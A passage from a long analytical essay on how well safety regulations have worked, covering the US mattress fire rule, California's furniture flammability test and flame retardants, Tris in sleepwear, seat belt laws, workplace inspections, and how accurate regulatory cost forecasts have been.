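Comparing deaths before and after the rule would mix its effect with the effects of better smoke alarms and any fall in smoking. *Estimating the Impact of 16 CFR Part 1633 on Bed Fire Outcomes* (Gilbert, Butry and colleagues, 2020) therefore used fires in sofas and other upholstered furniture as a comparison. Sofas contain similar materials to mattresses and are in the same homes, but the new rule didn't apply to them. The study compared 2005–2006 with 2015–2016 and included only fire departments that reported in both periods.

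They measured the change with this ratio:

(bed deaths after ÷ sofa deaths after) ÷ (bed deaths before ÷ sofa deaths before)

Suppose, with invented figures, that beds and sofas each caused 100 deaths a year before the rule. Ten years later, sofas cause 50 and beds cause 9. The ratio of bed deaths to sofa deaths has fallen from 1 to 0.18, a drop of 82%. Without the rule, bed deaths would presumably have halved as well, to 50, so the rule prevented 41 deaths a year rather than the full drop of 91.

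The study also found a relative fall of 82% in deaths from bed fires that began with a flame. The table shows the changes relative to sofa fires, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| How the fire began | Fires | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | −12% (−19 to −3) | −34% (−49 to −15) | −82% (−93 to −52) |
| Smoking | +1% (−10 to +13) | +13% (−11 to +44) | −0.2% (−37 to +58) |
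| All causes | +1% (−4 to +6) | −7% (−18 to +5) | −14% (−35 to +15) |

Deaths in flame fires fell much more than the number of fires, as expected from a rule that limits how fiercely a mattress burns. The result doesn't depend entirely on sofas, since Gilbert and colleagues also found that deaths per bed fire fell by 67%.

The evidence has some weaknesses. If people replaced their oldest mattresses first, 65% to 90% of the old ones had gone by the end of the period, and an 82% fall in deaths is plausible. If people replaced mattresses at random, only 50% to 60% had gone. In that case, even perfectly safe new mattresses couldn't have cut deaths by 82%, so chance or some other change must have contributed. One of the researchers, Richard Gann, had also helped to develop the test, as NIST acknowledges. Sofas were an imperfect comparison too, because California changed its furniture rule towards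 the end of the study. If that change made new sofas burn more easily, mattresses would look better by comparison, but few households could have replaced their sofas so quickly.

The results for fires started by smoking are less encouraging. Deaths didn't clearly fall, and in an analysis that allowed for the gradual replacement of mattresses, injuries rose by 38% relative to those in sofa fires. Some people who would once have died may have survived with injuries. Others may have been hurt because they stayed to fight a smaller fire, which would be a form of risk offsetting.

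A weaker cigarette test may also have contributed. The 1972 standard relied on a commercial cigarette that was especially likely to start a fire, but in 2008 the manufacturer announced that it would discontinue the cigarette. Laboratories may then have used newer cigarettes, which by law had to be less likely to ignite furniture. CPSC didn't require a replacement as strong as the original until October 2012, so mattresses may have faced an easier test for several years even though nobody had decided to relax the rule.

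### Lives saved and the original forecast

The size of the relative fall is clearer than the number of lives saved. In their summary, Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the rule prevented 170 deaths in 2015 and 2016 together (95% interval 63 to 352), or 214 (94 to 396) if they allow for the gradual replacement of mattresses. That is 85 or 107 a year. But they give 59 and 75 for the same two years in their conclusions and about 65 a year in their abstract, and they don't explain the differences.

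Every figure in the summary, including both ends of each interval, is about 2.9 times the matching figure in the conclusions, probably because the researchers scaled up the deaths in their sample of fire departments to represent the whole country. The figure of 65 is about two-thirds of the 95 people a year who died in flame-ignited bed fires in 2002–2005, so it may come from applying the 67% fall in deaths per bed fire to that number. It could also be a rough midpoint of 59 and 75, if those are annual figures.

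The highest estimate, 107 deaths prevented a year, exceeds the 95 deaths a year before the rule, so it can be right only if deaths would otherwise have risen. *Estimating the impact of the mattress fire safety Standard* (Gilbert, Butry and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the results, keeps a more cautious estimate of about 65 a year.

CPSC had forecast that the rule would prevent 240 to 270 deaths a year, about four times the estimate of 65. But the forecast included fires started by smoking and assumed that people had replaced every old mattress. The estimate covers only fires started by flames, at a time when many old mattresses were still in use.

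A fairer comparison uses the 110 people a year who were dying in flame fires when CPSC made its forecast. The agency expected the rule to prevent 69% to 78% of deaths overall, or 76 to 86 of these 110. The estimate of 65, for a time when some old mattresses were still in use, is close to that. For smoking fires, the same percentages imply 124 to 140 fewer deaths a year. If two-thirds of mattresses had been replaced by safer ones, smoking deaths should already have fallen by almost half, but the largest fall within the study's confidence interval is 37%. The forecast was therefore about right for flame fires but apparently much too optimistic for smoking fires.

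CPSC estimated that the rule would cost about $15 per mattress set and save lives worth about $45 per set over ten years, valuing each life at $5 million. By the same method, preventing 65 deaths a year is worth about $11 per mattress, and preventing 95 is worth about $17. The rule's benefits would then roughly equal its cost, rather than being three times as large. Including injuries, or using the higher values for a life that American agencies have since adopted, would make the result more favourable.

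CPSC also checked for side effects before it adopted the rule. Many of the more than 540 comments it received were about toxic flame retardants, chemicals that make a material harder to ignite or slow its burning. Its staff studied how much boric acid and other chemicals a sleeper might absorb and concluded that manufacturers could comply without creating an appreciable health risk.

Those checks missed some problems. CPSC told one commenter that the type of fibreglass in fire barriers was not considered hazardous. Years later, people who had removed the covers of some cheap mattresses complained that glass fibres had spread through their homes, and California has banned fibreglass in new mattresses from 2027. CPSC also saw no appreciable risk from decaBDE, a flame retardant in some barriers, but the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of it in 2021.

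### California's test of bare foam

California had introduced a very different rule for sofas in 1975. Under Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), a technician held a small flame against bare foam for 12 seconds, and the foam had to stop burning soon afterwards. The rule also included a cigarette test, but the flame test had more influence on how companies made furniture.

Ordinary polyurethane foam burns easily, and the cheapest way to pass California's open-flame test was to mix in a flame retardant, often at several per cent of the foam's weight. California never required flame retardants. The *Final Statement of Reasons* from the Bureau of Electronic and Appliance Repair, Home Furnishings and Thermal Insulation, which explains why the state replaced the rule in 2013, still describes the state's standards as performance standards. But it acknowledges that manufacturers mainly used flame retardants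 to meet the open-flame requirement. Many companies sold the same treated furniture nationwide because it was simpler than making two versions, so California's test affected homes in other states too.

The test's obvious weakness was that it used bare foam, without the fabric that covers it in a sofa. A flame that reaches a sofa normally ignites the cover fabric first, and the burning fabric then exposes the foam to a much larger and longer-lasting flame than the one in the test. CPSC had concluded that cover fabric affects how furniture burns more than the filling does. In addition, most deaths in furniture fires came from fires started by smouldering materials, usually cigarettes, rather than by small flames.

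Experiments support this criticism. In the early 1980s the fire scientist Vytenis Babrauskas found that treating foam to meet TB 117 made little difference to how finished furniture burned. CPSC researchers reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after burning chairs with treated and untreated foam.

It is hard to tell from fire statistics whether TB 117 prevented any fires. Comparing California with states that had no such rule is little help, because people in those states were buying the same treated sofas. Deaths from furniture fires fell sharply over the decades, but smoking declined and smoke alarms became common during the same period. The rule may have prevented some fires in which a match or lighter briefly touched exposed foam, but there is no good evidence that it prevented many.

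### The case for flame retardants

Chemical companies argued that slowing a fire even briefly can give a family time to escape. They often cited federal experiments from 1988, in which flame retardants in a room's contents would have given people about 15 times as long to get out. Babrauskas, who led the experiments, objected that the products tested contained far more retardant than ordinary TB 117 foam.

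The industry has better evidence from Britain. British rules introduced in 1988 require tests of the cover and filling together, and expose some foam to a much larger flame than California used. In 2009, consultants for the British government estimated that the rules were preventing about 54 deaths a year. Smoking and smoke alarms were changing too, so the estimate depends on how well the consultants separated their effects from those of the rules. If the estimate is roughly right, it supports strong open-flame tests, but not a weak one like California's.

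The trade association pinfa, which represents some flame-retardant manufacturers, cites the success of the American mattress rule. That success is a fair argument for testing furniture with flames, but a much weaker one for putting chemicals in foam. Most mattress makers protect the foam with a barrier, though some barriers contain chemically treated fibres.

Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing company, made a more careful objection when California proposed dropping the open-flame test. In its research, a room took more than 20 minutes to reach flashover when a fire barrier separated the sofa's cover from untreated foam. California could have required this level of protection without encouraging companies to treat the foam. The state replied that smouldering caused most of the deaths and promised a two-year study of barriers.

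### What the chemicals did

For many years, the most common flame retardant in American sofa foam was pentaBDE. It isn't chemically bound to the foam, so it escapes into household dust, which young children swallow when they put their hands in their mouths. In the 2000s, researchers found unusually high levels of it in the dust of Californian homes and in the blood of Californians.

Lam and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of children whose mothers were exposed to pentaBDE and related chemicals during pregnancy. A tenfold increase in exposure was associated with a loss of about 3.7 IQ points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 6.6. The studies were observational, so other differences between families could explain part of the association. But even a small effect would matter if millions of children were exposed, especially when the benefit to fire safety was doubtful.

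The only American manufacturer of pentaBDE stopped making it at the end of 2004, after California had voted to ban it. TB 117 remained in force, so furniture companies needed a substitute. Stapleton and colleagues (2012) tested foam from 102 American sofas and found flame retardants in 85% of them. About half of the sofas bought in 2005 or later contained chlorinated Tris, which manufacturers had removed from children's pyjamas in the 1970s because it might cause cancer.

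The chemical industry worked hard to keep the rule. In 2012 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that Citizens for Fire Safety, which presented itself as a coalition of people concerned about fires, was funded by the three largest makers of flame retardants. A burn surgeon testifying on its side told California lawmakers about a baby who died on a cushion without flame retardants, but the newspaper found no record of such a death. It also reported that tobacco companies had encouraged fire officials to support fire-resistant furniture, which drew attention away from proposals for safer cigarettes.

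This was a kind of regulatory capture in which suppliers to the regulated industry gained most. Furniture makers had to pass the test, and chemical makers sold them the chemicals they used to pass it. Stigler's theory emphasises an industry's wish to control its rivals, but a supplier can have just as strong an interest in keeping a bad rule.

### The replacement of TB 117

California changed its rule in 2013 and made compliance mandatory from January 2015. The new test, TB 117-2013, replaces the small flame with smouldering cigarettes and uses samples that include the cover fabric. The Bureau of Electronic and Appliance Repair, Home Furnishings and Thermal Insulation received about 30,000 comments in support. It expected many manufacturers to stop using flame retardants, but said the purpose of the change was fire safety and called any health benefit "ancillary". California banned most flame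 retardants in new furniture from 2020, and Congress made TB 117-2013 a national requirement from June 2021.

Exposure has fallen, although most of the early decline came from the ban on pentaBDE. In a study of pregnant women at a San Francisco hospital, levels of pentaBDE and related chemicals fell by about 65% between 2008–2009 and 2011–2012, before the new test existed. In Californian homes studied later, levels of flame retardants in dust also declined after people replaced an old sofa or its foam.

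The new furniture test's effect on fires is harder to determine, because no study as strong as NIST's work on mattresses appears to have measured it. A rise in deaths from open flames would support the objection that Underwriters Laboratories raised in 2013, but a fall in smouldering fires would be hard to attribute to the furniture, because cigarettes had also become safer.

### Tris in children's pyjamas

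The United States introduced flammability standards for children's sleepwear in the early 1970s. In the required test, a technician held a flame to the edge of a hanging strip of fabric for three seconds, and the average char could be no longer than seven inches. The test reasonably imitated a common accident, in which a child's loose nightgown brushed against a stove or heater. In 1977, doctors at a children's burn unit in Boston reported seeing fewer sleepwear burns. Changes in fashion may explain part of the decline, since close-fitting pyjamas catch fire less easily than loose nightgowns.

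Many manufacturers passed the test by treating polyester and similar fabrics with a chemical called brominated Tris. In January 1977 the scientists Arlene Blum and Bruce Ames reported that Tris caused mutations in bacteria, which suggested it might cause cancer. Animals developed tumours in tests, and in April CPSC banned the use of Tris in children's clothing. Researchers later found a breakdown product of Tris in the urine of children who had worn treated pyjamas.

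Some manufacturers switched to chlorinated Tris, but withdrew it after Blum and her colleagues found that it also caused mutations. These decisions didn't prevent its use in sofas. Each rule covered one product, so companies could move a chemical to a use that regulators hadn't noticed.

In 1996 CPSC exempted tight-fitting sleepwear and clothes for babies under nine months from the standard. Tight clothes burn more slowly because they leave little air next to the skin, and young babies are unlikely to reach a flame on their own. Some burn specialists objected to the change, but CPSC kept it after reviewing the evidence in 1999. The change meant parents could legally buy close-fitting pyjamas made of untreated cotton.

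### Why some tests worked better

The test for child-resistant lighters is a very close proxy for the real danger. Since 1994, companies have had to test most disposable lighters on children aged about three and a half to four. The children try to work lighters that can't produce a flame, and at least 85% of the children must fail.

Smith, Greene and Singh (2002) evaluated the rule by comparing lighter fires started by children under five with those started by older children, whom the design was less likely to stop. Children under five started 71% of these fires before the rule and 48% afterwards. The study estimated that the number of fires started by young children fell by 58%, and that the rule prevented about 100 deaths in 1998. This is among the better evaluations of any product rule, because both groups of children experienced the same changes in smoking and smoke alarms.

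A test can work without resembling the accident, however. In 2004, American states began to require cigarettes that tend to go out when nobody is smoking them. Laboratories test them by placing lit cigarettes on layers of filter paper, and no more than a quarter may burn to the end. A study in Massachusetts found that the state's law was associated with a 28% fall in the likelihood of residential fires caused by cigarettes. The test worked because a cigarette that goes out on paper is also likely to go out before it ignites a cushion. TB 117 failed because its test was a poor guide to how furniture burns: foam that survives a small flame may still burn when the cover over it is on fire.

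Good tests can also have bad side effects. The sleepwear test was probably closer to the real hazard than TB 117, but it encouraged companies to put a mutagen next to children's skin. For the 2007 mattress rule, CPSC reduced the risk of harmful side effects by studying the likely materials before requiring the test, although it overlooked what would happen when people opened the mattress covers. These successes with particular products don't show that the agency has been effective overall. Viscusi's *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* found no clear evidence in accident data that it had been.

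The time regulators took to correct these rules varied even more. CPSC banned Tris in sleepwear about five years after the first standard took effect, while California kept its test of bare foam for nearly forty. The harm from sleepwear had a clear cause and involved a product that every parent could recognise. The harm from sofas was spread thinly across millions of households, while a few chemical companies had a great deal to lose from a change, the imbalance that Olson described.

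When products last a long time, it takes longer to find out whether a rule worked and to fix any harm it caused. A mattress may stay in use for up to 20 years, so NIST had to wait about a decade after the 2007 rule to measure its results. A family that bought a sofa in 2004 may still have pentaBDE in its living room.

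## Measured effects of regulation on accidents and deaths

Evidence that the 2007 mattress rule saved lives does not show that safety rules usually do, and many rules have not been studied as closely. Testing the strongest sceptical claim, that rules do not reduce harm, requires evidence from many products, workplaces or states. Economists began looking for such evidence in the 1960s and 1970s, and the early results favoured the sceptics.

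### Electricity prices and the origin of the doubt

In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland were the first to check whether state regulation of electricity companies had lowered prices, as most economists assumed. About a third of American states did not regulate the industry around 1920, so Stigler and Friedland could compare regulated and unregulated states while allowing for differences in income, urbanisation, fuel prices and hydroelectric power. They found a price difference that was less than 5% and statistically weak, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* (1993).

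That figure came from two mistakes. Stigler and Friedland's data marked a regulated state with a 10 instead of the usual 1, and they used base-10 logarithms instead of natural logarithms. Both mistakes made the effect look smaller. A 25% cut in prices would have appeared in their results as about −0.0125, which looks like a cut of about 1%. When Sam Peltzman reran the main calculations with the original data, he found that regulation had lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half.

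The corrected estimate was still not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with either a large benefit or none. The data also covered prices, not safety. The study mattered mainly because it led economists to measure the effects of regulation instead of assuming that it worked.

### Car safety rules and careless driving

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. But *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) used national data over time to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate and found no reduction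 in deaths.

He explained this by risk offsetting. He argued that the devices saved some car occupants, but that drivers became less careful, killing more pedestrians and causing more non-fatal accidents. The offsetting would have to be large to cancel the benefit. If deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, drivers would need to have about 20% more equally serious crashes.

The main weakness of Peltzman's study is its estimate of how many people would have died without regulation. He had data from a single country, with one set of figures a year, while roads, drivers and traffic were all changing. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, objected that he had used unsuitable combined death rates and misleading proxy measures. Robertson corrected for these, took account of motorcycles, and found with the same model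 that regulation appeared to have reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour, but the protection from the safety devices was much larger.

In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his original study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it today to redo it. He still defends its underlying idea, that drivers respond to safety devices by taking more risks, and notes that his critics mostly dispute the size of this response in particular cases. The response may well differ between devices. For example, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering found in 2006 that riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes.

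### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

In 1985 Viscusi looked for effects of the CPSC, the agency behind the mattress and sleepwear rules, in national accident figures and the agency's hospital data on injuries from particular products. He found no clear evidence of a benefit in either, and concluded that any benefit was "too small to estimate reliably".

Safety caps are meant to stop children opening bottles of medicine and other poisons. Viscusi's most surprising result was that poisoning rates for products with the caps did not shift downwards after the caps were introduced. He thought that parents had become less careful, for instance by leaving caps off bottles, and that this had also increased poisonings from related products without caps. But he acknowledged that he could not separate the effect of the caps from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

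Some of Viscusi's data also ended too early to show a rule's full effect. Petty, a business law scholar, points out that most of the CPSC's bicycle standard took effect in 1976, while Viscusi's figures ended in 1981. Bicycles last at least seven years on average, so many of those in use were older than the rule, a limitation that Viscusi recognised. But a CPSC economist who studied the standard again in 1988 found no statistically significant link with the injury rate.

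Zick, Mayer and Snow took a more favourable view of the agency as a whole. In a 1986 review of its first decade, they concluded that a consumer group had overestimated the agency's effect by 155%, which implies a real effect about two-fifths as large as the group had claimed.

### Why a small effect can look like no effect

The first chairman of the Consumer Product Safety Commission told Congress that standards could prevent only 15% to 25% of the injuries associated with consumer products. Most of the rest presumably come from causes such as misuse, which a safer design may not prevent. Even a good agency would therefore have a limited effect on the national number of injuries.

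Suppose, with invented figures, that products injure a million people a year and that standards could prevent 20% of these injuries. The agency has written standards for products that cause a tenth of the injuries, or 100,000 a year. Those standards could prevent 20,000 injuries but actually prevent half that number. The agency therefore prevents 10,000 injuries a year, or 1% of the total, which may be well worth the cost.

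But the total also changes with the weather, the economy and what people buy. If these changes leave a margin of error of 6 percentage points either way, a researcher who estimates the effect correctly will report a 1% fall, with a 95% interval from a 7% fall to a 5% rise. For an agency that prevented nothing, the interval would run from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, so nobody could tell the two agencies apart. Such a result doesn't prove the sceptic right, because it is also compatible with 70,000 fewer injuries a year.

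A rule's effect is easier to detect in the kinds of accidents where it should be largest. For example, the benefit of the 2007 mattress rule was clear in fires that began with a flame but not in the total for all bed fires.

### Seat belt laws

Seat belt laws are a better test of risk offsetting than the car rules of the 1960s, because American states adopted them at different times. New York was the first, in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire had followed by 1997. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compares changes in states that adopted a law with changes elsewhere, using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997.

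Cohen and Einav estimated separately how much seat belt laws increased belt use and how much belt use reduced deaths. People are more likely to wear a belt when driving is dangerous, so directly comparing belt use with deaths could make belts appear to cause deaths. To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav used only the differences in belt use that they could attribute to the laws.

Seat belt laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement), and by about 11 points where they could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence (secondary enforcement). Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would prevent 1,500 to 3,000 road deaths a year, or 4% to 8% of the total.

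The government's estimate was 5,536 lives, or about 14%. A simple calculation from laboratory evidence gives roughly the same percentage. If a belt reduces the risk of death by 45% and nobody's driving changes, increasing belt use from 68% to 90% should cut deaths among car occupants by about 14%. The observed effect was smaller, possibly because some people drove less carefully once they wore belts, or because the people who obeyed the new laws were already cautious and so had less to gain.

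Cohen and Einav tested whether belted drivers take more risks by examining deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a driver's belt doesn't protect. They found no statistically significant rise in these deaths. Only about 5,000 of these people died each year, compared with 35,000 car occupants, so the study might have missed a small increase. But even a 5% increase would mean about 250 extra deaths, far fewer than the lower estimate of 1,500 lives saved.

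Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. They also used newer statistical methods that allow a law's effect to differ between states or grow over time. Primary laws reduced deaths among car occupants by 5% to 9%. Before states adopted a primary law, their death rates followed a similar trend to those in other states. In the main version of this test, deaths fell by about 5% in the year the law took effect and were about 9% lower after four years or more. This timing makes it unlikely that a gradual trend, such as better roads, explains the result.

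The evidence for secondary laws is weaker. The estimated reduction was nearly 4% with the older method but close to zero with one of the newer ones. In some versions of the analysis, states that upgraded from a secondary to a primary law also gained little, which is puzzling if primary enforcement is much more effective. Most tests found no increase in deaths outside cars, although a few that weighted states by population did. Risk offsetting may therefore exist, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it cancels the benefit of primary laws.

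Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, think that much other research on road safety is unreliable. Crash tests leave out the driver's choices. Police reports cover only people who crashed, so they omit the accidents that careful drivers avoided. Maheshri and Winston consider comparisons between states more credible, but these require a policy that changed in some places and not in others, which limits the questions they can answer.

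### Workplace inspections

Studies of workplace inspections face a similar problem. Inspectors usually visit dangerous workplaces, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others can make inspections seem to cause injuries. But if an inspector visits a factory after an unusually bad year, injuries will probably fall the next year anyway, which can make the inspection seem to have reduced them.

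In California, safety inspectors chose some workplaces in high-injury industries at random, which makes the effect of inspections easier to isolate. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not randomly inspected, using data from 1996 to 2006. In its review of the study, the US Department of Labor reports that inspections reduced injuries by 9.5% and the cost of workers' compensation claims by 26%. Inspections had no detectable effect on sales, employment, payroll, credit ratings or firms' survival.

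The study was not quite a randomised experiment, because the researchers didn't have the full list from which inspectors had drawn the names. They had to choose the comparison firms themselves, matching by industry and region. The Department of Labor therefore classed the design as non-experimental and rated the evidence as moderate, though it was reassured that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

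Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections caused "no discernible damage" to employers' ability to stay in business. This finding needs the same caution as Viscusi's failure to find a safety benefit. If inspections caused an extra 1% of firms to close, that would be only about four of the 409, which a study of this size could easily miss. The results do make it unlikely that inspections put many firms out of business.

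Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues reviewed 37 publications from Europe and North America in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (2026). They combined suitable studies with earlier ones and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury than uninspected ones (95% interval 3% to 43%). An earlier review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022), found that enforcement reduced the odds of an accident by only about 5% over three years or more. Both reviews suggest a reduction, but its size is uncertain. Schubert and colleagues found no study of the effect on occupational diseases, which can take decades to appear and may be harder for an inspector to prevent.

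Inspection studies also measure only the effect of an extra inspection in a workplace that already has rules, so they can't show how many lives the whole system has saved. The American trade union federation AFL-CIO claims that the Occupational Safety and Health Act has saved more than 712,000 lives since 1970, a figure that Schubert and colleagues repeat. The figure seems to come from comparing actual deaths with the number expected at the old death rate. The federation says that deaths have fallen by almost two-thirds while the workforce has doubled. At the old rate, about 30,000 workers would have died in 2023 instead of 5,283. If the number of deaths avoided each year grew steadily from zero to about 25,000, the total over 53 years would be roughly 660,000. The federation's figure therefore attributes almost the entire improvement to the Act, including the part that came from automation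 and the shift to less dangerous industries.

### Clean air rules

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required counties with particulate pollution above a new federal limit to regulate their factories more strictly. In 2003 the economists Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone reported that pollution and infant deaths fell more sharply in these counties between 1971 and 1972 than in counties below the limit. They estimated that a 1% fall in particulates reduced infant mortality by about 0.5%. The heavily polluted counties may have differed in other ways, but the result also held when Chay and Greenstone compared counties just above and just below the limit.

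Chay, Greenstone and Carlos Dobkin used the same law to study adults. Pollution again fell substantially in the strictly regulated counties, but deaths among adults and elderly people showed little sign of a matching decline. They did not take this as proof that cleaner air had no benefit for adults. An adult's health may depend on decades of earlier exposure, so any benefit would be harder to detect soon after a law takes effect than it is in newborns, who have breathed the local air only briefly.

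Official estimates of the lives saved by air pollution rules usually combine the fall in pollution with separate research on how pollution affects health, rather than counting deaths. If that research overstates the danger, the estimate will be too high even if the pollution measurements are perfect.

### Forecasts and results

American agencies estimate the costs, and often the benefits, of a major rule before adopting it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared the estimates for 25 environmental and workplace rules with later studies of what happened. It generally counted an estimate as accurate if the result was within 25% of the estimate.

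| What the agency forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Agencies understated the total cost of a rule in only two cases, although critics often suspect them of doing so to justify their rules. Later surveys have also tended to find that cost forecasts were too high. This is only limited support for regulation because, as Harrington and his co-authors point out, a rule may cost less than expected simply because it achieves less. Spending under a 1976 rule on coke ovens, for example, was far below the forecast mainly because many firms didn't fully comply.

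Their example shows why total cost alone can mislead. An agency expects each of 100 factories to cut its emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at a cost of $200,000 per factory. The total is $20 million for a reduction of 7,500 units, or about $2,700 per unit. Suppose the factories were emitting only 50 units each before the rule. They still spend $20 million, but the reduction is only 2,500 units, at $8,000 per unit. The forecast of total cost was correct, but each unit of reduction cost three times as much as expected.

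Some rules cost less than expected because people found better ways to comply. Officials once estimated that a limit on a pesticide residue in beef would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three. Equipment for removing sulphur dioxide from power station emissions captured about 95% of it, compared with a forecast of 80% to 85%. Legal Planet's *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) quotes the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as admitting that its models can't predict every way power companies might innovate to cut emissions.

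Agencies seem more likely to overestimate the cost of rules that rely on economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits or road charges. They overestimated the cost of seven of the eight such rules among the 25. Firms under these rules can choose the cheapest method and profit from finding a better one. By contrast, the EPA and the workplace safety agency OSHA did not consistently overestimate costs per unit. The EPA's forecasts were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four.

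Forecasts of benefits deserve at least as much suspicion as forecasts of costs. Agencies overestimated the reduction in pollution or exposure more than twice as often as they underestimated it. The EPA slightly underestimated the cost of repairs under a vehicle inspection programme but greatly overestimated how much they would reduce emissions. The official forecast of the benefits of seat belts was about two to four times as high as Cohen and Einav's estimate.

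The comparison leaves out several costs that agencies rarely try to estimate, including managers' time, abandoned investments and slower innovation. In some economic models, the long-run cost to society is 30% to 50% higher than firms' direct spending on compliance. Harrington and his co-authors caution that nobody has tested such models against real results. But a rule whose direct costs were lower than expected could still have had large unmeasured costs.

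### Which rules get studied

Researchers study only a small share of rules, and these may not be typical. Harrington and his co-authors consulted more than 50 experts and searched the published research, but found only 25 usable cases. Several experts remembered good evidence about a particular rule, but that evidence turned out not to exist. Agencies generally have little reason to commission such studies, since the results might embarrass them.

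Researchers' choice of which rules to study can badly distort estimates of how often regulation works. Suppose 20 of 100 rules greatly reduce harm and the other 80 do nothing. If researchers evaluate 15 of the successful rules, because their effects are easy to see, but only 5 of the others, they will find that 75% of the rules they studied worked, although the true share is 20%. If critics instead studied mainly rules they already suspected of failing, their estimate would be too low.

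The 25 cases overrepresent rules based on economic incentives, which made up nearly a third of the sample but only a tiny fraction of all regulation. Harrington and his co-authors suggest that this is because such rules produce better data and because economists, who see the approach as their own, are especially interested in how they perform. Since these rules also tended to cost less than expected, the sample probably makes agencies' cost forecasts look more pessimistic than they are for ordinary rules.

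Rules against rare disasters are especially likely to go unstudied, because there is so little to count.

### How much of the sceptical claim survives

Some safety rules do reduce harm. Deaths among car occupants dropped when primary seat belt laws took effect, and injuries fell at workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random. These results are consistent with risk offsetting only if it is much weaker than Peltzman originally estimated.

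Many rules probably do less good than their supporters forecast, and some may do none. The better studies of seat belt laws and inspections mostly find reductions of between 5% and 10%, which can save many lives but are far from nearly eliminating a danger. The effect also depends on the details of the rule. Seat belt laws, for example, have a clearer effect when the police can enforce them directly. The average success of regulation is unknown, so anyone who proposes a new rule needs evidence about that kind of rule.

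The objection that rules cost too much also remains unanswered. Viscusi pointed out in 1985 that a safety rule needs a safety benefit to be justified, but that the benefit alone doesn't make the rule worthwhile.

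## Measured effects of regulation on innovation

Agencies' estimates of a rule's cost usually leave out the products it delays or prevents. Economists have tried to measure this loss since the early 1970s. They have found that some rules greatly reduced innovation, while others changed its direction or had no detectable effect.

### How researchers measure innovation

Each of the usual measures of innovation misses something.

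| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Patents | Inventions that firms keep secret or can't patent, and the difference between a valuable patent and a worthless one |
| New products | Better ways of making old products, and the difference between a breakthrough and a minor variant |
| New firms | Innovation inside existing firms, and whether the new firm offers anything new |
| Research spending | Whether the research produces anything |
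| Release dates | Products that nobody developed |

Research spending can be an especially misleading measure of innovation when a rule requires tests. If a new law makes a drug company spend twice as much on trials but the company launches the same number of drugs, innovation measured by research spending will appear to have risen.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) counted both patents and applications to sell new medical devices. After regulators relaxed their requirements, applications jumped at once, partly because firms already had unsold designs. Patents rose gradually, which suggests that the change also led to new research.

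None of these measures shows whether an innovation was worth having. In a simple patent count, for example, a safer valve has the same weight as a more addictive cigarette.

### New drugs after 1962

In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over clinical trials and removed the time limit on the agency's decisions. The law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused birth defects, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law.

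Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year in 1951–1962 and 16.1 a year in 1963–1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) estimated how many they would have introduced without the 1962 drug law. His model, fitted to data for 1948–1962, predicted new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. It predicted 41 a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole gap of 25 to the law. After allowing for money saved on useless drugs, he estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on medicines. He left any effect on safety to a separate study.

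How much harm the law did depends on whether the missing drugs would have worked. Expert ratings that Peltzman collected suggested that less than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. If so, a law that blocked only ineffective drugs would have cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to about 37. But the FDA's own review eventually found that about 30% of more than 3,000 products approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective, although many of these products were not new chemicals.

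Peltzman's estimate has a weak counterfactual. The number of new drugs per year had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His model treated this as a temporary low and predicted a recovery, but it was fitted to only 15 years of data. If the number would have stayed at 27 without the law, then the law prevented about 11 new drugs a year instead of 25.

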